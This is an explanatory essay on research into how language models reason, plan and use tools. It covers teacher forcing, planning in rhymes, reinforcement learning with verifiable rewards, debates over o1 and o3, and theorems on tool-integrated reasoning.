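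Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the pattern, and the models worked through each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

Written reasoning also greatly extended what models could do in a single turn. The longest lists that leading models of 2025 could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy were:

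| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

LeCun's formula, applied to GPT-5's result, implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The final score doesn't show whether GPT-5 made so few errors or made more and fixed them. Sinha and colleagues point out that, by the same formula, an improvement that looks tiny on a test of short questions can make much longer tasks possible. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with 99.9 percent accuracy has an even chance of completing 693.

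Whether models notice their own mistakes seems to depend on how they were trained. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models were worse at correcting an error in their own output than the same error from somebody else. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake often made them correct it, so they had the ability but did not use it by default. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar test, with errors planted in the middle of a model's reasoning. Every model recovered some of the time, but all except the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

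### Training and generation are different

LeCun assumes that the model is usually right about the next token when the text so far is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan question this. They point out that "next-token prediction" refers to two procedures. When a model generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens. During training, it always continues from the correct ones, even where it would have written something else. This training method, called teacher forcing, remains the implicit standard, according to *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026). *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) describes the resulting mismatch: in training, each prediction is checked after a correct beginning, while in testing, the finished model continues from its own output and only the final output is checked.

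Compounding errors arise during generation. If the model has learned to predict the next token well, a program that checks its output and backtracks can still get a correct answer from it. But if teacher forcing never produced a good predictor, such a program can't help. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple puzzle to show that teacher forcing can fail in this way.

The puzzle is a graph in which several separate arms lead away from a central point. The model sees a shuffled list of all the connections, the starting point and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path between them. For example:

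```
connections:  2→8   7→3   5→2   9→4   7→5   3→9
start: 7      goal: 8
answer: 7 5 2 8
```

The only difficult choice is the first step, from 7 to either 3 or 5. A person would work backwards from the goal, since 8 can be reached only from 2, 2 only from 5, and 5 from 7.

Teacher forcing interferes with learning to work backwards. When the model has to predict the 2, its input already includes the correct 5, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 5. It can find the 8 the same way. The model quickly learns to copy connections like this, and those tokens then no longer help it learn the backward search. Only the first step still requires the whole search, which is very hard to learn from a single right-or-wrong signal at the end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its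 trainer.

They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a different type of network, each on 200,000 of these graphs. The models learned their training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than choosing an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about 20 percent of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, as we would expect if they had learned only the trick.

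Two changes to the training show that the networks were capable of more. When the training answers listed the path backwards, from goal to start, even the small transformer solved the puzzle. Hiding the correct tokens during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone, also worked on some of the easier graphs. On most of the others, the models could not even fit the training data.

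This is a clear case of a solution that a network can express but does not learn. However, the model trained on backwards answers also predicted one token at a time, with ordinary teacher forcing. The difference was in the training text. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that the first step requires a hidden chain of thought, the reversed path, which the original answers leave out. The experiment therefore shows that next-token training can fail when the text gives answers without the working behind them, but not that such training can't teach planning.

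Changing the training objective can help too. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at once. These models did better than next-token models at finding paths, solving logic puzzles and playing Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. Huang and colleagues also proved that this training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to the backward solution, in which it first attends to the end point and then traces the path back. A model trained this way can still write one token at a time.

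Later researchers mostly accept the original result, but they test the remedies under different conditions. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to training under the next-token objective, even with plenty of data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that some successful alternatives were trained on new graphs in every batch and do less well with the original fixed set of 200,000.

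Nobody knows how often the problem affects ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect it affects fiction. In a novel where the backstory resolves the conflict, a model can learn to deduce the resolution from the earlier chapters without learning that the author had to devise the backstory first. They admit this would be hard to test.

### Planning a rhyme

Researchers can look for planning in ordinary language by studying how models complete rhyming couplets. A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls improvisation. To plan, the model would have to choose the rhyming word in advance and write a line that leads up to it.

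In 2025, Anthropic researchers found planning of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line as well as its ending. When they injected features for an unrelated word while the model completed 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, possibly because their method missed some.

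Their intervention is important because finding information about a future word inside a model doesn't prove that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that we could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting in twos takes no planning. They therefore say a model is planning only if an internal representation of the future word causes the model to write it and also shapes the words that come before it.

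Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models for planning with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over "a". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80 percent of the time, and it did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the planned word. But this task requires planning only one word ahead. On couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it in advance, but the researchers saw no sign that the rhyme shaped the rest of the line.

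In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the ending to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui could not predict the word eight tokens ahead better than by guessing from word frequencies.

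*What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of planned rhymes in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. This does not necessarily conflict with Ma and Rui's result. They tested where a model stores the information it uses to rhyme, and a model could store it at the end of the first line and still choose later words that lead up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's finding is harder to reconcile, since they looked for an effect on those later words and did not find one.

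One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a next-token predictor can never look beyond the next token. Training rewards the model for predicting every token in a line, and the numbers it computes at one position remain available at all later ones, so early computation can improve later predictions. It is still unclear how far ahead models usually plan without writing anything down, but evidence from open models suggests that it is often not far.

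### Traces of the training objective

Training may affect how well a model does even the tasks it can do. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) starts from the idea that we can predict a system's quirks from the problem that shaped it. Language models learned to predict likely text, so they should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks such as reversing a list of words, where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness. The paper also predicts a weaker effect from how likely the question is. Experiments on several models supported both predictions.

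Reasoning models were an obvious test, because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The same procedure works for any message, but o1 decoded 92 percent of messages correctly when the hidden text was very likely and 47 percent when it was very unlikely.

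The o1 model was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task was. Earlier models did far better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, while o1 was almost perfect at both. Some of the gap between common and rare tasks returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

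McCoy and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may drift towards likely text while it writes its reasoning, or favour likely answers when it chooses between lines of reasoning. They couldn't tell which was right, because OpenAI showed users only the length of the reasoning, not its contents. The length still revealed a difference on acronyms, where o1 scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters but used far more tokens with second letters.

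## Is a reasoning model without tools still a pure language model?

Without tools, a reasoning model such as o1 can generate text the way GPT-2 did, but it was trained differently, with a verifier marking its own answers right or wrong. Whether it is a pure language model depends partly on whether a verifier used only in training should count as a tool.

### Learning from checked answers

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming problems with tests. A training step goes roughly like this:

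1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It changes the weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

In a common version, the size of the push for answer i is its advantage:

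Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if a right answer contains a useless detour, training makes the detour more likely too.

The method can only reinforce correct answers that the model has already produced. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

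In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a pretrained model with a trillion weights, without showing it any human-written solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. After the first stage of this training, it averaged 84.2 percent over single attempts on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. The researchers first used simple rules to check the answers, but switched to a second language model as the judge because answers to harder problems could often take several valid forms.

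The trained model numbered its steps and double-checked its results, although nobody had rewarded it specifically for this. It also wrote "brain fart" when it suspected a mistake and "wing it" when it was about to guess. Tang and colleagues suspect that these phrases come from internet forums in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning had changed the model's training goal, but the model still used what it had learned by predicting text.

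### What were o1 and o3 doing?

Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, outsiders had to guess how the model worked. The argument grew in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The preview scored 75.7 percent with a modest amount of computation and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent earlier that year.

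Chollet, who created the test, thought that a language model by itself could not have done this. In his view, ordinary language models store millions of small programs and fetch whichever one fits the prompt, but they cannot combine them into a new program for an unfamiliar task. He proposed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, each acting as a program written in English, while a separate evaluator model guided the search. He compared this to the tree search in DeepMind's AlphaZero and pointed to the tens of millions of tokens o3 could use on a single puzzle. He admitted that outsiders could "only speculate" about the details.

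Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was similarly unsure whether o3 still qualified as one. People who built such models disagreed. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, who called o1 "just an LLM trained with RL" and wrote that o3 came from scaling up the same training. Denny Zhou, who worked on reasoning at Google DeepMind, called combining search with current reinforcement learning a "dead end". He thought the beauty of these models was that they generated their thoughts autoregressively, without searching over alternatives.

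Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI first believed that o1 searched while answering, with a verifier checking each step, but he changed his mind in the Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. The search theory rested partly on an OpenAI chart in which o1's accuracy rose with the computation it used per answer, which suggested that the amount of search could be adjusted directly. Lambert showed that such a chart could be made without that control, by sampling many answers to each question, sorting them by length, and plotting the accuracy of each group. He concluded that the search probably happened during training, when reinforcement learning tries out many chains of thought and keeps what works.

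A reader suggested a third possibility in the comments. OpenAI could search during training, then write up the results as a single chain that starts with a bad answer and turns to a better one. A model trained on such chains would seem to search even though it was only writing one stream of text.

This dispute is partly about words. If a model tries one approach, gives up and tries another within one chain of thought, we can call that a search, and Zhou could still call it autoregressive generation. But Chollet also made the factual claim that an evaluator outside the chain chose between branches.

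ARC Prize's published token counts can be explained without such an evaluator. On the 100 semi-private puzzles, the cheaper run used 6 samples per puzzle and 33.5 million tokens in total, and the expensive one used 1,024 samples per puzzle and 5.7 billion tokens. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the expensive run's total was larger because it took more samples. A sample of that length fits in one chain of thought, since Tang and colleagues allowed their model up to 64,000 tokens for an answer.

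Later evidence also favours McAleese's account. When DeepSeek published the recipe for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it reported that it had tried tree search without success. Ring-Zero then showed that reinforcement learning alone can lead a model to check its work and change its approach within a single chain of thought. Its success without human-written reasoning also counts against Chollet's view that such systems depend on chains of thought from human experts.

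None of this proves how the o3 preview worked, and nobody outside OpenAI could test the same system later. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model. The released version scored 41 percent at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium. ARC Prize noted that other systems with a single chain of thought clustered around 30 percent, and thought o3 might use a better sampling method, but again called this speculative.

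### One chain or many attempts

Even if McAleese was right about the model, the 87.5 percent score came from multiple runs. Within one chain, the model can read its earlier attempts and decide when to stop. It cannot do this across separate runs, so something outside them has to produce the final answer, perhaps by taking the most common one or by asking another model to choose. ARC Prize reported how many samples o3 used but not how they were combined into one answer. The score therefore did not come from a single unselected stream, which is one of the five properties of purity, even if every sample came from an ordinary language model.

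By contrast, Ring-Zero's AIME scores measure single chains of reasoning. Tang and colleagues also ran the model 64 times on each problem, but only to average the results. A second stage of reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2026 score to 92.5 percent.

The best-known results without tools come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they are harder to classify. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better, according to Scientific American. The South China Morning Post describes both as general-purpose reasoning models that worked in natural language, unlike earlier systems.

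OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours with "no tools or internet" and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, as Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of answering. The extra computation could mean longer chains of thought, more parallel attempts or both, so his statement rules out the use of outside tools but not selection among several attempts. OpenAI was not an official entrant, and three former medallists graded its proofs.

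Google was more open about parallel attempts. It announced that Gemini Deep Think had worked in natural language from start to finish, and that the model used "parallel thinking" to explore and combine several possible solutions before answering, rather than following a single linear chain of thought. Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about IMO questions. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the IMO certified Google's results. As Google pointed out, the certification covered the proofs, not the system that produced them.

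DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, shows that a system can be elaborate without using any conventional tool. DeepSeek trained a language model to find faults in written proofs, then used that model's scores as the reward for training a model to write them. For the hardest problems, the system generated many proofs, scored them with further runs of the model, and repeatedly refined the best ones. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students. It used no proof checker or code interpreter, so "without tools" is an accurate description. But that description leaves out the system's heavy reliance on search outside the model, which makes it different from one model writing one answer.

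*AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, in The Standard, reports that in July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) both announced perfect scores at that year's IMO. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits RedNote with the first perfect score by an AI model. A score of 42 does not show whether a model wrote one proof per problem or chose the best of thousands, so these results raise the same question as those of 2025.

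### Does the training add abilities?

A reasoning model is close to an ordinary language model if reinforcement learning only makes it better at using what it learned from text. If the training creates abilities that the earlier model lacked, the verifier has contributed more. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after reinforcement learning.

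*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem.

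An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10 percent of its attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Training raises A to 90 percent and lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model almost certainly solves A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, so it averages about 96 percent. The trained model averages 50 percent because it never solves B.

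In one of the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. They also found that, before this training, the model already assigned fairly high probability to the solutions it produced afterward. They concluded that the training did not produce fundamentally new reasoning.

One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Under this rule, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts.

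But guessing can't explain everything. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to 25 very hard problems that it had occasionally answered correctly, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. They saw the same crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tracked which problems a model gained and lost. They studied ProRL, an unusually long run of reinforcement learning on a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's examples. Its second version solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Results for the first version show how much the number of attempts matters:

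| Task | Attempts per problem | Starting model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

In the graph-colouring result, the starting model could solve every problem if it made 2,048 attempts and a perfect checker picked out a correct one. After training, it solved 96 percent of them at the first attempt with no checker, because the ability to select correct answers was now in its weights. In use, the trained model is therefore still a pure language model on this task, although its accuracy came from training with a checker.

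Wu and colleagues explain that a language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so in principle it could produce any correct solution that fits within its length limit. The dispute over whether a model can solve a problem is therefore about how rare a success has to be before we call the problem out of reach. In a test limited to 256 attempts, a solution that appears once in 10,000 will usually be missed, so it will look like a new ability if training makes it common.

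Limits on answer length can create the same impression. Yang (*What Outcome RL Buys*, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the reasoning models they started from. When answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82 percent of the change in scores came from whether the model finished within the limit. Yang then gave the starting models 64,000 tokens on the problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit. Their score rose from 44 to 80 percent, above the trained models' 68 percent. When the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, the trained models improved mainly by answering correctly more often.

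Yang counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model had finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, such cases added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, and most of these cases did not hold up when checked. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test of the same idea, using 29 school-level problems that a model had got right only after training. Given up to 64 attempts, the untrained model solved all 29.

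There is some evidence against this. Tang and colleagues measured the share of problems that their trillion-weight model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. This share grew early in reinforcement learning, then levelled off while accuracy on single attempts kept rising. They call the two phases "discovery" and "sharpening". But they describe the discoveries as patterns that were dormant after pretraining, and they think reinforcement learning cannot supply a mathematical concept that the pretraining data lacked.

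Cai and colleagues report a larger expansion. Their method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method combined reinforcement learning with imitation. In each round, they found problems that the model could barely solve or could not solve at all, then trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of them. Once the model could sometimes solve such problems, reinforcement learning could reward its successes.

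Imitation also did better on this measure in two direct comparisons. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 outperformed the same model without that training at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same problems using either reinforcement learning or worked examples. With one attempt on Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8 percent and worked examples 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, worked examples scored 66.9 percent and reinforcement learning 55.2 percent. So the older method, predicting the next token of existing text, can be better at extending what a model can solve, provided that good solutions already exist. Recent models are already trained on reasoning traces during midtraining, so some of that extension happens before reinforcement learning starts.

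A model could also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with the number game Countdown. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers, and built expressions with different structures, than those in their training. The researchers argue that counting successes over many attempts doesn't reveal this kind of learning.

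It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in the first place. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models seemed to learn this from rewards. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of algebra problems where each answer feeds into the next, reinforcement learning did not help models that knew the individual steps but had never seen them combined. It did teach models that had seen worked examples with two parts to solve chains of three to five.

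*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tests how far a model can combine skills in new ways by having it write programs that simulate moving, bouncing objects. After reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model could write simulators for situations that required several skills it had learned separately, which it could almost never do before. It still almost never succeeded on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as a path that repeats perfectly.

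## What changes when a model can run code or search the web?

A model without tools writes every token of its reasoning itself, so reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already writes some of the time. A tool adds text the model did not write to the context. Whether this gives the model new abilities or just reduces the work it has to do depends on the kind of tool and on how much text the model is allowed to write.

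### One tool call, step by step

Suppose someone asks how many prime numbers there are below ten million. A model connected to a Python interpreter might handle the question like this:

1. The harness builds a prompt that contains the question and explains how to request Python.
2. The model writes, one token at a time, that it will count the primes with a program, and then writes the program.
3. The harness detects the end of the program and stops sampling.
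4. The interpreter runs the program and returns 664579.
5. The harness turns this result into tokens and adds them to the context.
6. Sampling resumes. The model now predicts the next token of a text that already contains the right number, and it writes the answer.

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, compare two ways of doing step 3. The harness can wait for the model to write a special marker after its code, but it may miss the call if the model leaves the marker out. It can also stop the model as soon as the text contains a complete block of code, which they found less error-prone.

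Many systems run each program from scratch, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, kept variables and functions from one call to the next so the model did not have to write them again. They allowed at most 15 calls per problem in their tests. If a program crashes, the error message goes into the context just as a result would, and the model can try to fix the code.

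The network does the same calculation throughout. By the chain rule, the probability of the transcript is still a product with one factor per token, but the model supplies the factors only for the tokens it writes. If the interpreter always returns the same output for the same program, each token in that output has a factor of one. A model without the interpreter would have to predict those tokens itself.

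### Computing, finding out and acting

Some tools, such as calculators, Python interpreters and equation solvers, compute a result that follows from what the model sends them. In principle, the model could work out the same result itself, given enough tokens and no mistakes. It may even have memorised some results, such as the number of primes below ten million, which appears in many tables.

Other tools supply information that a model cannot get by reasoning, such as this morning's weather in Oslo or the contents of a company's private database. A search engine can also return facts that were in the training data, but this helps only if the model has forgotten them or never learned them properly.

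A third group of tools acts on the world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in 2026, lists filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar as examples. It also reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That score has no text-only equivalent, because a model that can only write text can describe how to fill out a form but can't submit one.

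These categories apply to individual tool calls rather than to software, since an interpreter with internet access can count primes, download a page and send an email in the same program. Files and databases also serve as storage, which lets a model work on problems that need more room than its context window. The long string in Schuurmans and colleagues' universal computer had a similar role.

### The oracle theorem

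Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that tools expand what a language model can do. They use three definitions of what is within a model's reach:

- The support of a model, for a given prompt, is every text that it could write with a probability above zero.
- The empirical support is every text that it would write with a probability of at least some threshold ε. If ε is 0.001, these are the texts that each turn up at least once in a thousand attempts on average.
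- The feasible support under a token budget B consists of strategies rather than texts. Two texts belong to the same strategy if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm. A strategy is feasible if the model has some chance of writing at least one version of it that fits within B tokens, counting the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tools.

Wu and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't make a model produce any text outside its original support. Lin and Xu want to show that tools can get around this limit.

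Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that answers each new question with m random bits and always repeats its answer if asked the same question again. Suppose a problem can only be solved with the box's output. A model with access to the box sends the question and gets the right bits. A model without access has to guess them, and each extra bit halves its chance. If the two models are otherwise identical, then for any particular correct transcript:

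P(text only) = P(with tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

Because the transcript is the same in both cases, the text-only model has to write the request to the tool and then guess the reply correctly. If the reply is 20 bits long (m = 20) and the model with the tool writes a given solution half the time, the text-only model writes it about once in two million attempts. With a threshold of 0.01, the solution is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model.

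The equation is correct, but it concerns information that the text-only model can't have. If you ask two people for the number in a sealed envelope and let only one of them open it, better reasoning won't help the other. The argument therefore applies much better to search engines, to which Lin and Xu extend it in an appendix, than to Python.

The random oracle is an idealised version of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 256 bits. But SHA-256 is a public algorithm made up of simple operations on 32-bit numbers. A model could in principle work through it in writing, and its chance of success would then depend on how often it made a mistake, rather than being the 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of guessing the output. Python can't produce the output of a true random oracle either, because it too can only run algorithms.

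Lin and Xu's proof also has a gap. They argue that the text-only model's empirical support lies entirely inside that of the model with the tool, because a model can always answer without its tool, so any text that was possible before is still possible. This is true of plain support, but a text can remain possible and still fall below the threshold for empirical support. Suppose a text-only model writes a certain solution 20 percent of the time. Given Python, it uses code nine times out of ten and writes the old solution only 2 percent of the time. With a threshold of 5 percent, that solution is no longer in the model's empirical support.

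The other half of the proof, the strict gain, does not hold for plain support. The text-only model has a one in two million chance of guessing the transcript, so the transcript is still in its plain support. The proof therefore shows inclusion for plain support and a strict gain for the other kind.

The theorem can still be proved, because it claims only that some suitable case exists. If a text-only model guesses evenly among all possible strings, no string reaches the threshold, so the model's empirical support is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. But this does not show that a model never loses anything when it gains a tool.

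### The budget theorem

Lin and Xu's second theorem is more relevant to Python. One of their examples is a loop that checks every number up to ten million. The program is a few dozen tokens long, and it would be about the same length if the limit were ten. Writing out all ten million checks in words, at ten tokens each, would take 100 million tokens, while their experiments allowed 16,384 per answer.

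The theorem generalises this. For any token budget, some problems are large enough that a model with an interpreter can carry out a certain strategy within the budget but a text-only model cannot. Many puzzles have this form, including the Tower of Hanoi, where a few lines of code can generate a million moves.

However, for any fixed problem, a large enough token budget removes the advantage, which fits with Merrill and Sabharwal's result on long chains of thought. The budget theorem is therefore about how many tokens a model needs. The interpreter still does the ten million checks, but they don't add to the token count.

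It is hard to call comparing a text-only model with one that can run code unfair, because the interpreter does only a tiny share of the computation. A model with eight billion weights does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to write a single token, which is probably more than a simple loop of ten million steps needs in total. Writing out the loop in words would therefore take vastly more computation than running it as code.

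Some of Lin and Xu's other examples are less convincing. They point out that one short call to a numerical library can solve 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns, whereas a written solution would take millions of steps. But the million coefficients have to reach the interpreter. If they are in the prompt, which Lin and Xu's definition counts, both models have used a huge number of tokens before they start. The saving is real only if the numbers are already in a file or a short formula generates them.

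The theorem also rules out only strategies, so a model may still reach the same answers another way. One problem in their paper concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon can be inscribed in a circle of radius a + b. Their model turned the geometry into an equation, wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs, and got 940.

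A little analysis of the same equation shows that a pair works exactly when one number is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. A text-only model that noticed this could finish well within the budget, whereas testing all 10,000 pairs in words would be hopeless. To prove that a problem is out of reach without code, we would have to show that it has no such shortcut.

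### Does Python raise the ceiling?

Lin and Xu tested their ideas on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, letting it run Python as it worked. They then measured how many problems it could solve at least once in up to 256 attempts. Their largest test used the 512 hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, that they could mark automatically.

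| Attempts per problem | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| 16 | 72.3% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

Yue and colleagues had found that, after text-only reinforcement learning, the original model usually caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew. Here, the text-only model did not catch up with the model that had Python. With 256 attempts, the model with Python solved 79 problems that the text-only model never solved, or 15.4 percent of the test. It failed on nine problems, or 1.8 percent, that the text-only model had solved. Those nine failures may be partly bad luck, but a model with a tool may also neglect approaches it would otherwise have tried.

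The two models in this comparison had different training. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version with the same reinforcement learning and plotted its accuracy during training. But for the test with many attempts, they compared the trained model using Python with the plain Qwen3-8B. The difference therefore combines the effects of the tool and the training.

This matters most for single attempts, because reinforcement learning usually improves those even without tools. Judging by Yue and colleagues' results, a trained text-only model given 256 attempts might have done no better than the plain one, or worse. So the 13.7-point gap at 256 attempts is better evidence that the tool helped than the 15.4-point gap at one attempt.

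The token limit is another reason for caution. Bai, Min and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B without tools, but with a limit of about 10,000 tokens. It averaged 44.6 percent on the 2024 AIME and 32.5 percent on the 2025 one. In Lin and Xu's tests, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, it averaged 63.3 and 51.8 percent. The two teams used different sampling settings, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many answers were cut off at the lower limit. A higher limit might have raised the text-only scores further, as we would expect from the budget theorem.

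Bai, Min and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They changed only the prompt given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. In one condition they asked it to reason in text, and in the other they invited it to write Python, which the harness ran. On all four tests, the model solved clearly more problems over many attempts when it could use code. With the largest numbers of attempts, it even did better than a version trained by reinforcement learning with the same tool. Python therefore extended the range of problems the model could solve without extra training.

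When the version trained with Python had to reason in text alone, its performance dropped sharply, apparently because it had come to rely on running code. This complicates any comparison between a model's scores with and without tools, because a model trained to use tools may score lower without them than it would have if it had been trained to reason in text alone.

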